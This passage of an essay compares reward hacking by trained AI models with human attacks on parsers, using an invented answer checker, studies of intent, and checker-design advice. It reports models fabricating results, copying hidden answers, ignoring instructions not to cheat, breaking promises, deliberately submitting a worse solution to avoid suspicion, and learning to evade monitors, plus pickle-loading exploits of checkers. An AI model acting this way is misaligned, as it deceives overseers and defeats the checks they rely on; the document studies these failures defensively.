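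In the simplest case, the balance is easy to calculate. Let the checker accept 61 on a share u of the problems, and let the model write it equally often on all of them and have the same pass rate V on each. Where the checker accepts 61, the answer scores 1 − V above the average, and elsewhere it scores V below. The overall push is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

At a pass rate of 50%, training therefore promotes a wrong answer that the checker accepts on 75% of the problems. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, training suppresses the same answer, so an exploit can become more common early in a run and less common later. The formula shows the direction of one effect and predicts individual problems poorly. Its sign matched the exact change from other problems only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A version that accounts for where the model writes the wrong answer was right for 70%.

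To confirm that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, all starting from the same weights. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 accepted it, the exploit share fell by 9 percentage points and accuracy reached 96%.

Hacking rose overall at some learning rates and fell at others. The table shows the percentage-point change in the exploit share for the model with shared parameters.

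| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All 64 share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

In every row, the widely accepted answer did better than the scattered ones. But at the highest of these rates, training promoted even the scattered ones, and accuracy collapsed. The +2.8 is an average over ten runs whose final exploit shares ranged from 2% to 56%. The median run ended slightly below the starting level.

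The experiment of most practical interest compared two repairs to the checker, which initially accepted one wrong answer on every problem and 64 others on one problem each. One patch removed the universal answer and the other removed the 64 scattered ones, so both closed the same number of holes. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy after training was 99% with the first patch and 91% with the second. At 0.003, the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. The checker's own scores stayed above 97% with either patch, so no one could have told from the training record which patch worked better. A policy with separate parameters for each problem also showed a gap of about 6 points, so sharing parameters across problems probably caused most of the 38-point gap but hardly any of the 8-point gap at the lower learning rate.

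This is a tiny model, and the researchers planted its wrong answers in advance. They suggest that the same effect may explain why some studies find that training amplifies exploits and others don't, but they haven't tested this on language models. If the effect occurs in language models too, all three faults in the invented checker are the dangerous kind, since an empty answer, a repeated line or the secret string works on every problem. A typing error in one reference answer would matter less, because training on the other problems would mostly correct the mistake that the error rewards.

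A human attacker doesn't average results this way. If one browser accepts a forged certificate and five reject it, the attacker notes which one accepted it and uses the certificate there. The five rejections don't make the attacker less able to produce such a certificate.

### Partial credit from inside the parser

Some automated attackers get more feedback than a final score. A fuzzer is a program that feeds altered inputs to another program, usually to find crashes. Zalewski (2014), in *(kind of) new tool*, announced a fuzzer called american fuzzy lop, or AFL, which adds small probes to the target's code and records the steps the program takes from one piece of code to the next. When an altered input causes a new step, AFL keeps that input and alters it further. Security engineers call this coverage-guided fuzzing.

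A few months later, *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) described an experiment in which Zalewski gave AFL a program that reads JPEG images and a text file containing only the word "hello", but no information about the JPEG format. The program rejected both the file and a copy in which AFL had changed the first byte to 255, the value with which every JPEG begins. But the copy made the program take a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept it. Starting from this copy, AFL soon found the right second byte, and the program began to report missing image data instead. After about six hours on an eight-core computer and several hundred million runs, AFL had produced a valid JPEG, a blank grey image 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

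Partial credit helped AFL just as working byte by byte helped Vaudenay. If AFL had received only a yes or no at the end, its search for a complete image would never have finished.

AFL would do well against fault B for the same reason. Number words make the checker run its conversion code, and a repeated answer line makes it run the branch for repeated lines. AFL would keep an example of each, although both earn a reward of 0, and could then splice them together. At the policy's own rates, collecting the two examples takes a couple of thousand responses instead of a million. AFL wouldn't flag the result as an exploit, since nothing crashes, but an engineer who fed it only wrong answers could treat every acceptance as a fault. Fuzzers of this kind can also discard test cases that others already cover, according to an article from the computing association USENIX (2016), so the engineer doesn't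 have to read thousands of near-duplicates.

Fault C would be almost as hard for AFL as it is for the policy. Zalewski gives a nearly identical example, a program that compares part of its input with a secret password in a single operation. A partly correct string takes the same path as a wrong one, so AFL gets no feedback from a partial match. He expected that a general tool would have to analyze the program much more deeply to get past such a check.

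A reward checker can take many paths through its code too, but it returns only a final 0 or 1. The score doesn't show which branch the response reached, how close it came to acceptance, or which of its 600 tokens made the difference. Teams restore some of this information by rewarding intermediate steps, as the bonus for number words did for fault B. An agent may also get some of it from error messages. For example, "no reference found for repeated answer" would show which branch the response had reached and what was missing there, even if the response scored 0.

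## Whether anyone intends the exploit

Intending an exploit here means choosing an input because one predicts that the parser will wrongly accept it. Someone who forges a bank's certificate clearly does this, since they send it expecting the browser to accept it. The hypothetical policy leaves an answer empty because earlier rewards made empty answers more likely, which doesn't require any expectation about the checker. It is harder to tell whether a policy ever acts with intent. This matters to a defender because a warning can only work on an adversary that makes predictions.

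### A definition that can be tested

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intent by comparing actions. An agent intends to cause an outcome o with action a if some other action a′ would be just as good for the agent once somebody guaranteed that a′ also caused o. If U is how much the agent values the result and E is the average over whatever is uncertain, the condition is

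E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′), with o guaranteed].

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car is a foreseen side effect, since he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

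Suppose someone copies fault C's secret string into the invented checker. They value acceptance at 1, and the effort of copying reduces that to 0.9. Typing a random number takes no effort, but the checker will almost certainly reject it, so it is worth about 0. If acceptance were guaranteed, typing a random number would be worth 1, which is more than 0.9, so the person intends acceptance. If only a wrong answer were guaranteed, typing a random number would still be worth about 0, so the wrongness of the answer is a side effect, like Alice's car.

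To intend an exploit, whoever chooses the input must therefore choose it to get it accepted and must believe that the answer is wrong. A student who writes a correct answer to get the marks meets only the first condition.

The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons. A donor may want to help others, impress friends and get a tax deduction, and any one of these alone might not be enough. Ward and colleagues guarantee all the reasons together and require that no smaller set would be enough, which excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter. Intent also depends on beliefs. Suppose a man driving to kill his uncle loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death. Similarly, a policy that unknowingly writes a buggy program does not intend an exploit, even if the program passes the tests.

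Nobody can read a model's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition of intent, which checks whether the agent's behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed in advance. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice and switches actions only for a strict gain. Real models only approximate such an agent. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it gave the first reply in order to get the user help.

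The same test can mislead, because a sentence that fixes an outcome can easily change something else as well. GPT-4 translated a French text with instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

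In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask a related question, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different results. In their example, a mouse on an icy square tries to go left or right but slips the wrong way one time in four. The cheese is 90% likely to be on the right, so going right finds it 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time, going right would succeed 30% of the time, and a mouse that knew this would go left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it fails the test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The mouse passes even if it learned about the cheese by trial and error. Passing therefore shows that behaviour is directed at an outcome, but not that anyone predicted the outcome.

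### Applying the test

If the invented team repaired fault A and retrained from the beginning, empty answers would score 0 and would not spread. The training process would then have produced a different policy, so it passes the test for being an agent, and Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent in their sense. It also passes the behavioural test for intending acceptance, because if the checker gave full marks to every response, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would push the policy towards empty answers.

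The training process, however, does not meet the other condition. Moya and colleagues proved that it handles a false positive exactly like a correct answer, so it can't believe that an answer is wrong. It also makes no prediction, since the score arrives before the update. The process is directed at reward, and exploits are one way to get it.

The trained policy needs a separate test. If the team repairs the checker after training without retraining the policy, the policy keeps writing empty answers. Kenton and colleagues compare such cases to a thermostat attached to a heater that someone has converted to cool the room. The thermostat keeps switching as before, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. Ward and colleagues discuss a game-playing agent that behaved in the same way. It had learned to collect a coin that was always at the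 right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

A person who hadn't heard about the repair would also keep using the exploit, so a fair test has to tell both the human attacker and the policy about it. An attacker who sees that the new source code lacks fault C's debugging branch will stop using the string at once. The drifted policy may well keep giving empty answers even when its prompt says the checker now rejects them, because a very small model that often stops before writing anything has probably learned a habit that does not depend on what the prompt says about scoring.

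The hard case is a policy that reasons about its checker. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a classifier and report how well it worked. The model read the program that checked submissions and inferred that it required a model file and a report with three numbers, but never loaded the model file. It then made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file. This would have failed if the program had loaded the file, and a model that reads checkers would probably have noticed that.

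In another of Thaman's episodes, OpenAI's o3 copied precomputed answers from a folder that the task description did not mention. When the folder was removed, the agent solved the task honestly. This is weaker evidence about intent than it looks, because any system stops copying a file that is no longer there. A better test would leave the exploit available and change only whether it earns reward.

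### The argument that there is no intent

Arguably, a reward checker's adversary has no intent. Training only makes sampled responses more or less likely according to their scores, which requires no model of the checker. Zalewski's fuzzer likewise produced a valid JPEG without a model of the format. If the policy also produces its responses without predicting what the checker will accept, no part of the system chooses an input for its expected effect.

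IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four games with planted loopholes. In one, models answered questions and then reported whether their answers were correct, with only occasional audits. They learned to claim success whether or not they were right. In another, they learned to follow safety rules for prompts in one writing style but not in another. In both games, the models found the exploit by chance, received a reward, and repeated it more often. In a third game, which rewarded summaries for overlapping words, shortcuts earned reward from the start. The article calls such behaviour deceptive, but chance followed by amplification would produce it without a plan to deceive anyone.

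The premise about sampling is nearly right, except that an update for one response also changes the probability of similar responses the policy never wrote, because their probabilities depend on the same parameters. This doesn't require foresight either. The premise about sorting holds for every training method described so far, but the premise that the policy makes no predictions is weak.

That premise was safe for older systems. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, points out that the program had no general knowledge of what a race was or what its designers wanted. A language model has learned about races, tests and cheating from its training text. It can also write thousands of words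 of reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning it can consider several answers, predict how the checker will treat each one, and choose the one that should pass, all before any score exists.

Training still only selects among responses, but those responses now contain plans. If planning around the checker earns more reward than an honest attempt, training makes that planning more common. A process without intent can produce a policy with intent, much as natural selection, which plans nothing, produced animals that plan. The argument against intent therefore holds for the training process but doesn't settle whether the policy intends the exploit. That depends on whether the policy's predictions about the checker guide its choice of response.

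### What models write about their exploits

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on long computer tasks that had an honest solution but also shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among the models that show their reasoning, 72% of the runs with an exploit contained an explicit reason for the exploit.

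The reasons vary in how much they show about intent. In one typical example, the model remarked that a folder probably held precomputed summaries and that looking there would be quicker than searching the raw logs. This explains the shortcut but gives no sign that the model thought it illegitimate. In the classifier run, the model listed what the checker looked at and concluded that made-up numbers would pass. This is much closer to intent as defined here, because the model predicted that the checker would accept a false report.

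Even a clear statement like that doesn't prove intent. A sentence about fooling the checker can spread just because it appears alongside the exploit, as the polite phrase did with fault B, even if it doesn't help cause the exploit. The model was also trained on many accounts in which people explain their cheating, and it can reproduce the explanation as easily as the act. A person could test this by replacing the rationale with one that recommends the honest route and letting the model continue. If it exploits the checker just as often, the original rationale probably didn't cause the exploit.

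A missing rationale proves just as little. In the remaining 28% of the exploits, a monitor that reads the reasoning would have found no explicit reason. Evidence from inside the models also suggests that their text can leave out things that affect their behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader, a program that scores its output, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the behaviour changed and the training reward fell, so the representation had influenced both in that model.

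Thaman's harder tasks offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second difference is too small to be reliable by itself. One would expect this from an agent that compares how much work each route takes, but it would also happen if a model tried shortcuts only after its honest attempts had failed, without looking ahead.

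In 2025, METR asked o3 to speed up a program for training language models and told it not to cheat. METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the percentages, which show how often o3's first reply described a plan to exploit the scoring.

| Addition to the prompt | Plans to exploit the scoring |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
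| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each condition had 20 runs, so the gap between 80% and 70% is only two runs, and none of the instructions had a clear effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven newer agents. They exploited planted shortcuts in 57.1% of their runs, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid.

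METR also showed o3 one of its own plans, in which a program returned the scorer's precomputed answer instead of calculating anything, and asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" all ten times. These answers show that o3 could recognise the plan as wrong when asked, but not that it made this judgement while writing the plan. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

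A policy that pursues the score against the user's wishes will keep using an exploit when told to stop, but so will a policy with a fixed habit. Ignoring the instruction therefore doesn't show whether the exploit is deliberate. The instruction changes what the user wants but not how the policy is scored. To tell the two policies apart, one has to change what the model believes about the scoring.

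### Giving a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by training two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy was trained on thousands of articles, memos and forum posts describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the roles. If the two copies then behave differently, the difference should come from their beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the other party wants.

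The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The example of GPT-4 and the explosive had this problem, since the added sentence carried more information than intended. The opposition between the grader and the user also matters, because in early trials with only one belief, models tended to infer that everybody else wanted the same thing. Following the grader could then equally have been an attempt to please the user.

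Most of the experiments used harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a list in one compact line or in a loop. If R₁ is the share of programs with the compact form when the grader prefers it and users prefer loops, and R₂ is the share when the preferences are reversed, the measure is

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Each term is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the measure comparable when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which party a version had been trained to please. It failed mainly on the version trained to please users, which it scored as leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

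They then tested four checkpoints saved during o3's reinforcement learning. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership, or a fictional European law. The measure changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to invented documents in general.

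A further experiment concerned honesty rather than style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its assignment only by breaking the promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
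|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% was also close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so it already behaved much as if it expected a reward for finishing at any cost. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

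Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, which it had learned to pass by altering the tests. When choosing between the compact form and the loop, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so learning only to alter tests would not explain the larger shifts towards the grader's preferred Python style.

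These experiments are the best evidence so far that a policy can act on a prediction about its checker. The style experiments alone do not show intent to exploit, because neither style is wrong. The promise experiment comes closer to showing it, because the documents told the model what its developers wanted and it did the opposite. In one transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

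This evidence calls for caution because the checkpoints come from a single training run and had no safety training, so they are not the o3 that people used. The tasks were mostly short. Training on 20 million tokens of invented documents produces a new model, which the researchers did not compare broadly with the old one on unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust the documents a good deal before the method worked, so a model that shows no difference may not have absorbed them. These limitations don't explain very well why the late checkpoint reacted so much more strongly than the early one to the same documents. Some policies therefore probably choose exploits on purpose, although the small models that drifted into empty answers probably didn't.

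### Deterrence

The threat of prison can stop a burglar who never gets caught, because the burglar thinks about it beforehand. In training, a penalty has an effect only if it is actually applied, and applied often enough to change the average score.

Suppose the invented policy never solves a particular problem, and an empty answer scores 1 while every other response it gives scores 0. If the team adds a monitor that catches a share d of the empty answers and sets their score to 0, an empty answer scores 1 − d on average. That is still higher than any other response unless the monitor catches every empty answer. If a caught answer scores −1 instead, the average is 1 − 2d, which falls below 0 only when the monitor catches more than half.

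Penalising exploits can also train a policy to conceal them, even if nobody plans this. Suppose an exploit comes in two versions, and the monitor catches one 90% of the time and the other 10%. If an exploit scores 1 when missed and 0 when caught, the versions earn 0.1 and 0.9 on average, so training favours the one the monitor tends to miss. For this reason, METR suggests using a monitor's findings to fix the scoring instead of punishing the model.

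A policy that predicts its grader can be deterred in a more human way. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But this restraint depends on that belief and may disappear when the model concludes that nobody is checking. By contrast, METR pays people to attempt the same tasks and pays them more for better scores, yet it knows of only one who cheated as the models do.

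### Choosing a target and knowing when to stop

A human attacker chooses which parser to attack. Someone who wants money will forge a bank's certificate and leave a hobby site alone, and if the bank's parser is sound, they may try its supplier. The training process can't choose its target, because the team decides which checker scores which prompt. An agent has some choice within a single response. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried others. Changing the method while keeping the aim is a fairly good sign that the aim explains the behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

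Human attackers also stop when they have what they want. A thief with the money has little reason to break into the same account again, and extra attempts increase the risk of discovery. In training, a reward on one problem doesn't reduce the value of a reward on the next, so an exploit keeps spreading until nearly all the responses to a prompt score the same and the advantages vanish. An exploit that earns reward is therefore likely to take over most of the output, which makes it easy to see in the log.

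A policy that can predict how inspectors will react might avoid a perfect score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Selection for the highest score wouldn't directly produce this behaviour, which requires some expectation about how a reader will react. The behaviour also removes the suspiciously perfect scores that METR used to find many of its cases.

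### Taking the habit to a new checker

Suppose the invented team replaces its checker. The new one rejects empty answers, but a programmer has again left a secret string in a debugging branch. The policy that drifted into giving empty answers now scores 0 and has to start over. An agent that learned to read the checker's source and look for a way to pass can find the new string the same way. Looking for faults works on nearly all parsers, whereas a habit tied to one trigger carries over only to those with the same fault.

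IBM Research found that exploits learned in one game often transferred to others and helped models find new exploits sooner. Models fine-tuned on a cheating model's output also cheated more. This doesn't require intent, because two games may reward similar habits, but it means that replacing the checker doesn't undo what the policy has learned. METR, for example, gave o3 no reward and did not update it during testing, so the model's attempts to manipulate the scoring must have come from earlier training.

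Inoculation prompting is a countermeasure that tries to limit what the policy learns from an exploit without preventing the exploit. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the scoring is allowed. An exploit then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn a general disregard for what people want. Rogero reports that this has reduced the spread of cheating into other kinds of misbehaviour, though it has gaps and nobody understands very well why it works.

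## LangSec conclusions that hold against a learner

Conclusions 1, 2, 4 and 5 hold for both a policy and a human attacker because their premises don't include anything about who submits the input or about the submitter's knowledge, plan or purpose. These conclusions concern what a machine does with a given input, and the machine does the same thing whether a human attacker typed the input or a policy sampled it.

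### Input as a program

Input acts as a program (Conclusion 1) because a parser's next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol it reads, and the input supplies those symbols. Whatever determines the input therefore also determines the parser's path from its starting state.

Dullien explains this as a symmetry between two mathematically equivalent views. A programmer thinks of the code as the program and the input as its data. To an outsider, the code and the contents of memory are fixed and only the input varies, so it is just as accurate to call the input the program and the memory its data.

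Whether a sequence of inputs is an exploit under Dullien's definition depends on the machine alone, although the definition uses words for things people do, such as choosing and programming. Given a method for moving the machine from an intended state into a weird one, exploitation consists of setup (choosing the right intended state to start from), instantiation (entering the weird state) and programming (sending inputs that make the weird machine break a security property). Weird states can also arise without an attacker. Besides programmers' mistakes, Dullien lists hardware faults that flip bits and storage errors that corrupt the program's code.

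In the invented checker, a response without an answer leaves the reward variable at 1. The intended checker never rewards a missing answer, so a reward of 1 here is a weird state. The exploit is a very short program, the word "Answer:" followed by nothing. A tester who types this on purpose and a policy that stops early submit the same exploit.

In Dullien's proof about the toy password server, the attacker chooses a probability distribution over machines that send queries and read the replies. The defender then stores a random password and secret, and a machine drawn from the distribution interacts with the server. The server is secure if, for every distribution, n queries obtain the secret with probability at most n/2³². A policy that sends queries is also such a distribution, so the guarantee covers it regardless of how it was trained.

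The attacker must fix the distribution before the defender draws the secret. If every episode of a training run used the same secret, later versions of the policy would depend on the replies earlier versions received, and n would have to include every query in the run. With ten queries in each of 76,800 responses, the limit would still be only about 0.018%.

Dullien's intended machine exists mostly in the programmer's head. Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, replace it with something written down, namely a program V in a high-level language. They write V↓ for the compiled version, and B for the behaviour of either version in given surroundings, which include whatever supplies the input. The exploits of V are then

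Exploit(V) = {A in 𝒜 : there is no C with B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓])}.

The arrow ↦ links a behaviour of the original program to the matching behaviour of the compiled one. Surroundings A are an exploit if they make the compiled program do something the original would not do in any surroundings C. The set 𝒜 specifies what an attacker can do, such as sending text but not writing to memory. It doesn't specify what the attacker knows or wants.

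In one example, the original program asks for a whole number and displays the record of the user with that number. The compiled version accepts any text and pastes it into a database query. If the text is "0 OR true", the database returns every user's record, which no whole number could cause. The definition also covers accidents. If the high-level language assumes unlimited memory, any use that exhausts the real computer's memory counts as an exploit.

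This definition needs two adjustments to apply to a reward checker. V must be the checker the team intended, because the invented checker's three faults are all in its written code, and a compiler would translate them faithfully. The behaviour must include the response as well as the score. If it included only the score, no wrong answer would be an exploit, since the intended checker also returns 1 for a correct answer.

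Paykin and colleagues offer a variant of the definition that accounts for the attacker's knowledge, meant for attackers who can't read the source code. Suppose a programmer writes a password into the source, and an attack makes the compiled program print it. The main definition doesn't count this as an exploit, because surroundings that already contained the password could have printed it too. The variant changes which leaks count as exploits, but the input steers the machine under either definition.

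### Judging arbitrary programs

Conclusion 2 applies when a checker has to judge submitted programs. If a submission may be any program in a Turing-complete language, no checker can both always reach a verdict and accept exactly those programs that do the task correctly on every input.

If someone had such a checker for the task "return the square of a given number", they could use it to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. For any program M and input w, they could write a program P that receives a number x, runs M on w, discards the result, and returns x². P returns the correct square for every x if M stops on w, and never returns anything if M runs forever. The checker would therefore accept P exactly when M stops on w.

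No program can solve the halting problem. If a program H could, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, H's answer is wrong either way.

This argument holds even if nobody is trying to fool the checker. P is a mechanical edit of M, and M can be any program, including one whose author doesn't know whether it stops.

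Real checkers only determine whether a program passes a limited number of tests within a time limit of, say, ten seconds. This is decidable because the checker can wait until the limit, but a program that passes may still be wrong on other inputs. Because memory is finite, testing every case is possible in principle, but a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

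The theorem also does not determine which mistakes the checker makes. A checker that always gives a verdict must be wrong about some program, but it can make all its mistakes by rejecting correct ones. For example, it could accept only programs that come with a machine-checked proof of correctness. It would reject correct programs that lack a proof but never accept a wrong one, provided the formal statement expresses the task properly. This condition is not easy to meet. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for Lean, a language for formal proofs, which reported 4,833 problems and confirmed 398 of them with mechanical proofs. Some statements were trivially true and others were unprovable.

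Test suites tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying.

### Code that runs before the verdict

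Conclusion 4, that a program should recognise the whole input before acting on any of it, holds regardless of who wrote the input. Acting on part of an input changes the program's state. If the rest turns out to be invalid, rejecting the input may not undo that change, so some invalid inputs will affect a program that rejects them. A LangSec handout adds that mixing checks with processing creates so many reachable states that nobody can analyse them properly.

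A checker that accepts stored objects can have a severe form of this problem. To save an object or send it to another program, a programmer serialises it, which converts it from a structure in memory to a string of bytes. The receiving program deserialises the bytes to rebuild the object. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small stack machine, and these can call a function named in the file with arguments that are also in the file. This is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but it means that loading a file can run whatever code its writer chose.

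Suppose an agent must submit a trained classifier as a pickle file, which a checker loads before measuring the classifier's accuracy. Loading the file runs its instructions with the checker's permissions. Before the measurement starts, those instructions may have replaced the function that measures accuracy or written a perfect score to the results file. Inspecting the loaded object is too late, because the instructions have already run and may have altered the inspection code.

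Comparing objects can cause a similar problem even if loading them is harmless. Python lets an object define its own equality test, so if the checker uses "==" to compare a submitted object with the reference, the submitted code may determine the result.

Full recognition requires a format that the checker can read without running anything. The task could require a classifier's predictions on 1,000 test cases, written as one whole number per line, instead of the classifier itself. Before any other code used the file, a recogniser would read it to the end and confirm that it consists of 1,000 lines of digits, which can't call a function. If the data need nesting, the checker could use JSON, a text format for lists and labelled values. Sassaman and colleagues consider JSON closest to what they recommend for exchanging complex objects.

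For programming tasks, the checker has to run the submission, so it also needs to be isolated from the submitted program. One process runs the program without access to the expected outputs or the score and returns only bytes. Another process recognises those bytes and compares them with the expected outputs. The program can then affect the score only through an output that the recogniser accepts. This would prevent the exploit in EleutherAI's testbed in which a program altered objects that it shared with the checker. It would not catch a program that prints memorised answers to the tests, because those answers have the right form.

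In the invented checker, full recognition would block two of the three faults. A recogniser that had to find a valid number before any other code could affect the reward would reject fault A's empty answer. It would also reject fault C's twelve letters, even if its programmer didn't know about the debugging branch. Fault B would remain if the format allows repeated answer lines, because the input is then valid and the mistake is in how the checker handles it. Sassaman and colleagues likewise expect a provably correct parser to reduce the attack surface greatly without making a system unexploitable.

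### When two checkers must agree

Conclusion 5 concerns parser differentials, which Momot and colleagues regard, with inadequate recognition, as one of two common patterns in input-handling bugs. It requires only that one component approves an input, another acts on it, and the two read at least one input differently. An honest sender whose formatting is unusual can supply that input as easily as a forger can.

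Whether a designer can rule out such inputs depends on the grammar. For two regular languages, a program can run both automata side by side and track the pair of states they are in. If one automaton has 50 states and the other 80, there are at most 4,000 pairs, so the program can list every reachable pair and look for one in which only one automaton accepts. If there is none, the languages are the same.

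When a stack can grow without limit, there is no finite list of pairs to check. An algorithm can still decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars are equivalent, but no algorithm can do this for context-free grammars in general, again because of the halting problem. Given any program and input, one can write a context-free grammar that generates every string except a complete record of that program running until it stops. If the program never stops, no such record exists and the grammar generates all strings. An algorithm that could decide whether this grammar is equivalent to one that generates all strings would therefore solve the halting problem. More powerful classes of grammar include the context-free grammars, so equivalence is undecidable for them too.

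Two parsers must at least recognise the same language, but they can accept the same strings and still extract different data, as the browsers did with the forged certificate. One answer checker might read "1,024" as a single number, while another reads it as the pair (1, 24).

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how much widely used mathematics checkers differ in practice. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is certainly a false negative, so nobody has to judge individual cases. Other changes, such as adding 1 to an integer, alter the meaning, so accepting one is a false positive. Together, the 43 transformations produced 307,420 verdicts.

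The four checkers were two settings of the Math-Verify library, a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and a cascade that compares the text, then the numerical values, and finally the algebra. Math-Verify's default setting looks for answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, while the other looks for plain expressions.

| Checker | Accepted equivalent rewrites | Accepted, without synthetic references | Returned a verdict | Accepted off-by-one answers, reference 10,000 or more |
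|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 84.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | 100% | 0% |

The audit scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle, so Xin is not quite right to describe the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a result on identical inputs. Removing the 2,000 synthetic reference answers also changes the ranking, putting the cascade slightly ahead of the normaliser.

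The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 rewrites. Here, too, some of the difference is by design, since 8,313 rewrites had forms that the plain-expression setting isn't designed to handle. But even if the settings disagreed on all of those, they also disagreed on about 7,300 (32%) of the other 22,953. The normaliser and the cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of the rewrites for which both returned a verdict, although they are different programs.

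Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting on forms it claims to handle. It accepted the LaTeX code for one half but rejected the same code with a full stop after it. The cascade was right about every equivalent rewrite it judged, but it returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7%. A team has to decide what reward to give when there is no verdict. If the reward is 0, correct answers go unrewarded, and if the score stays at an initial value of 1, the team has recreated fault A.

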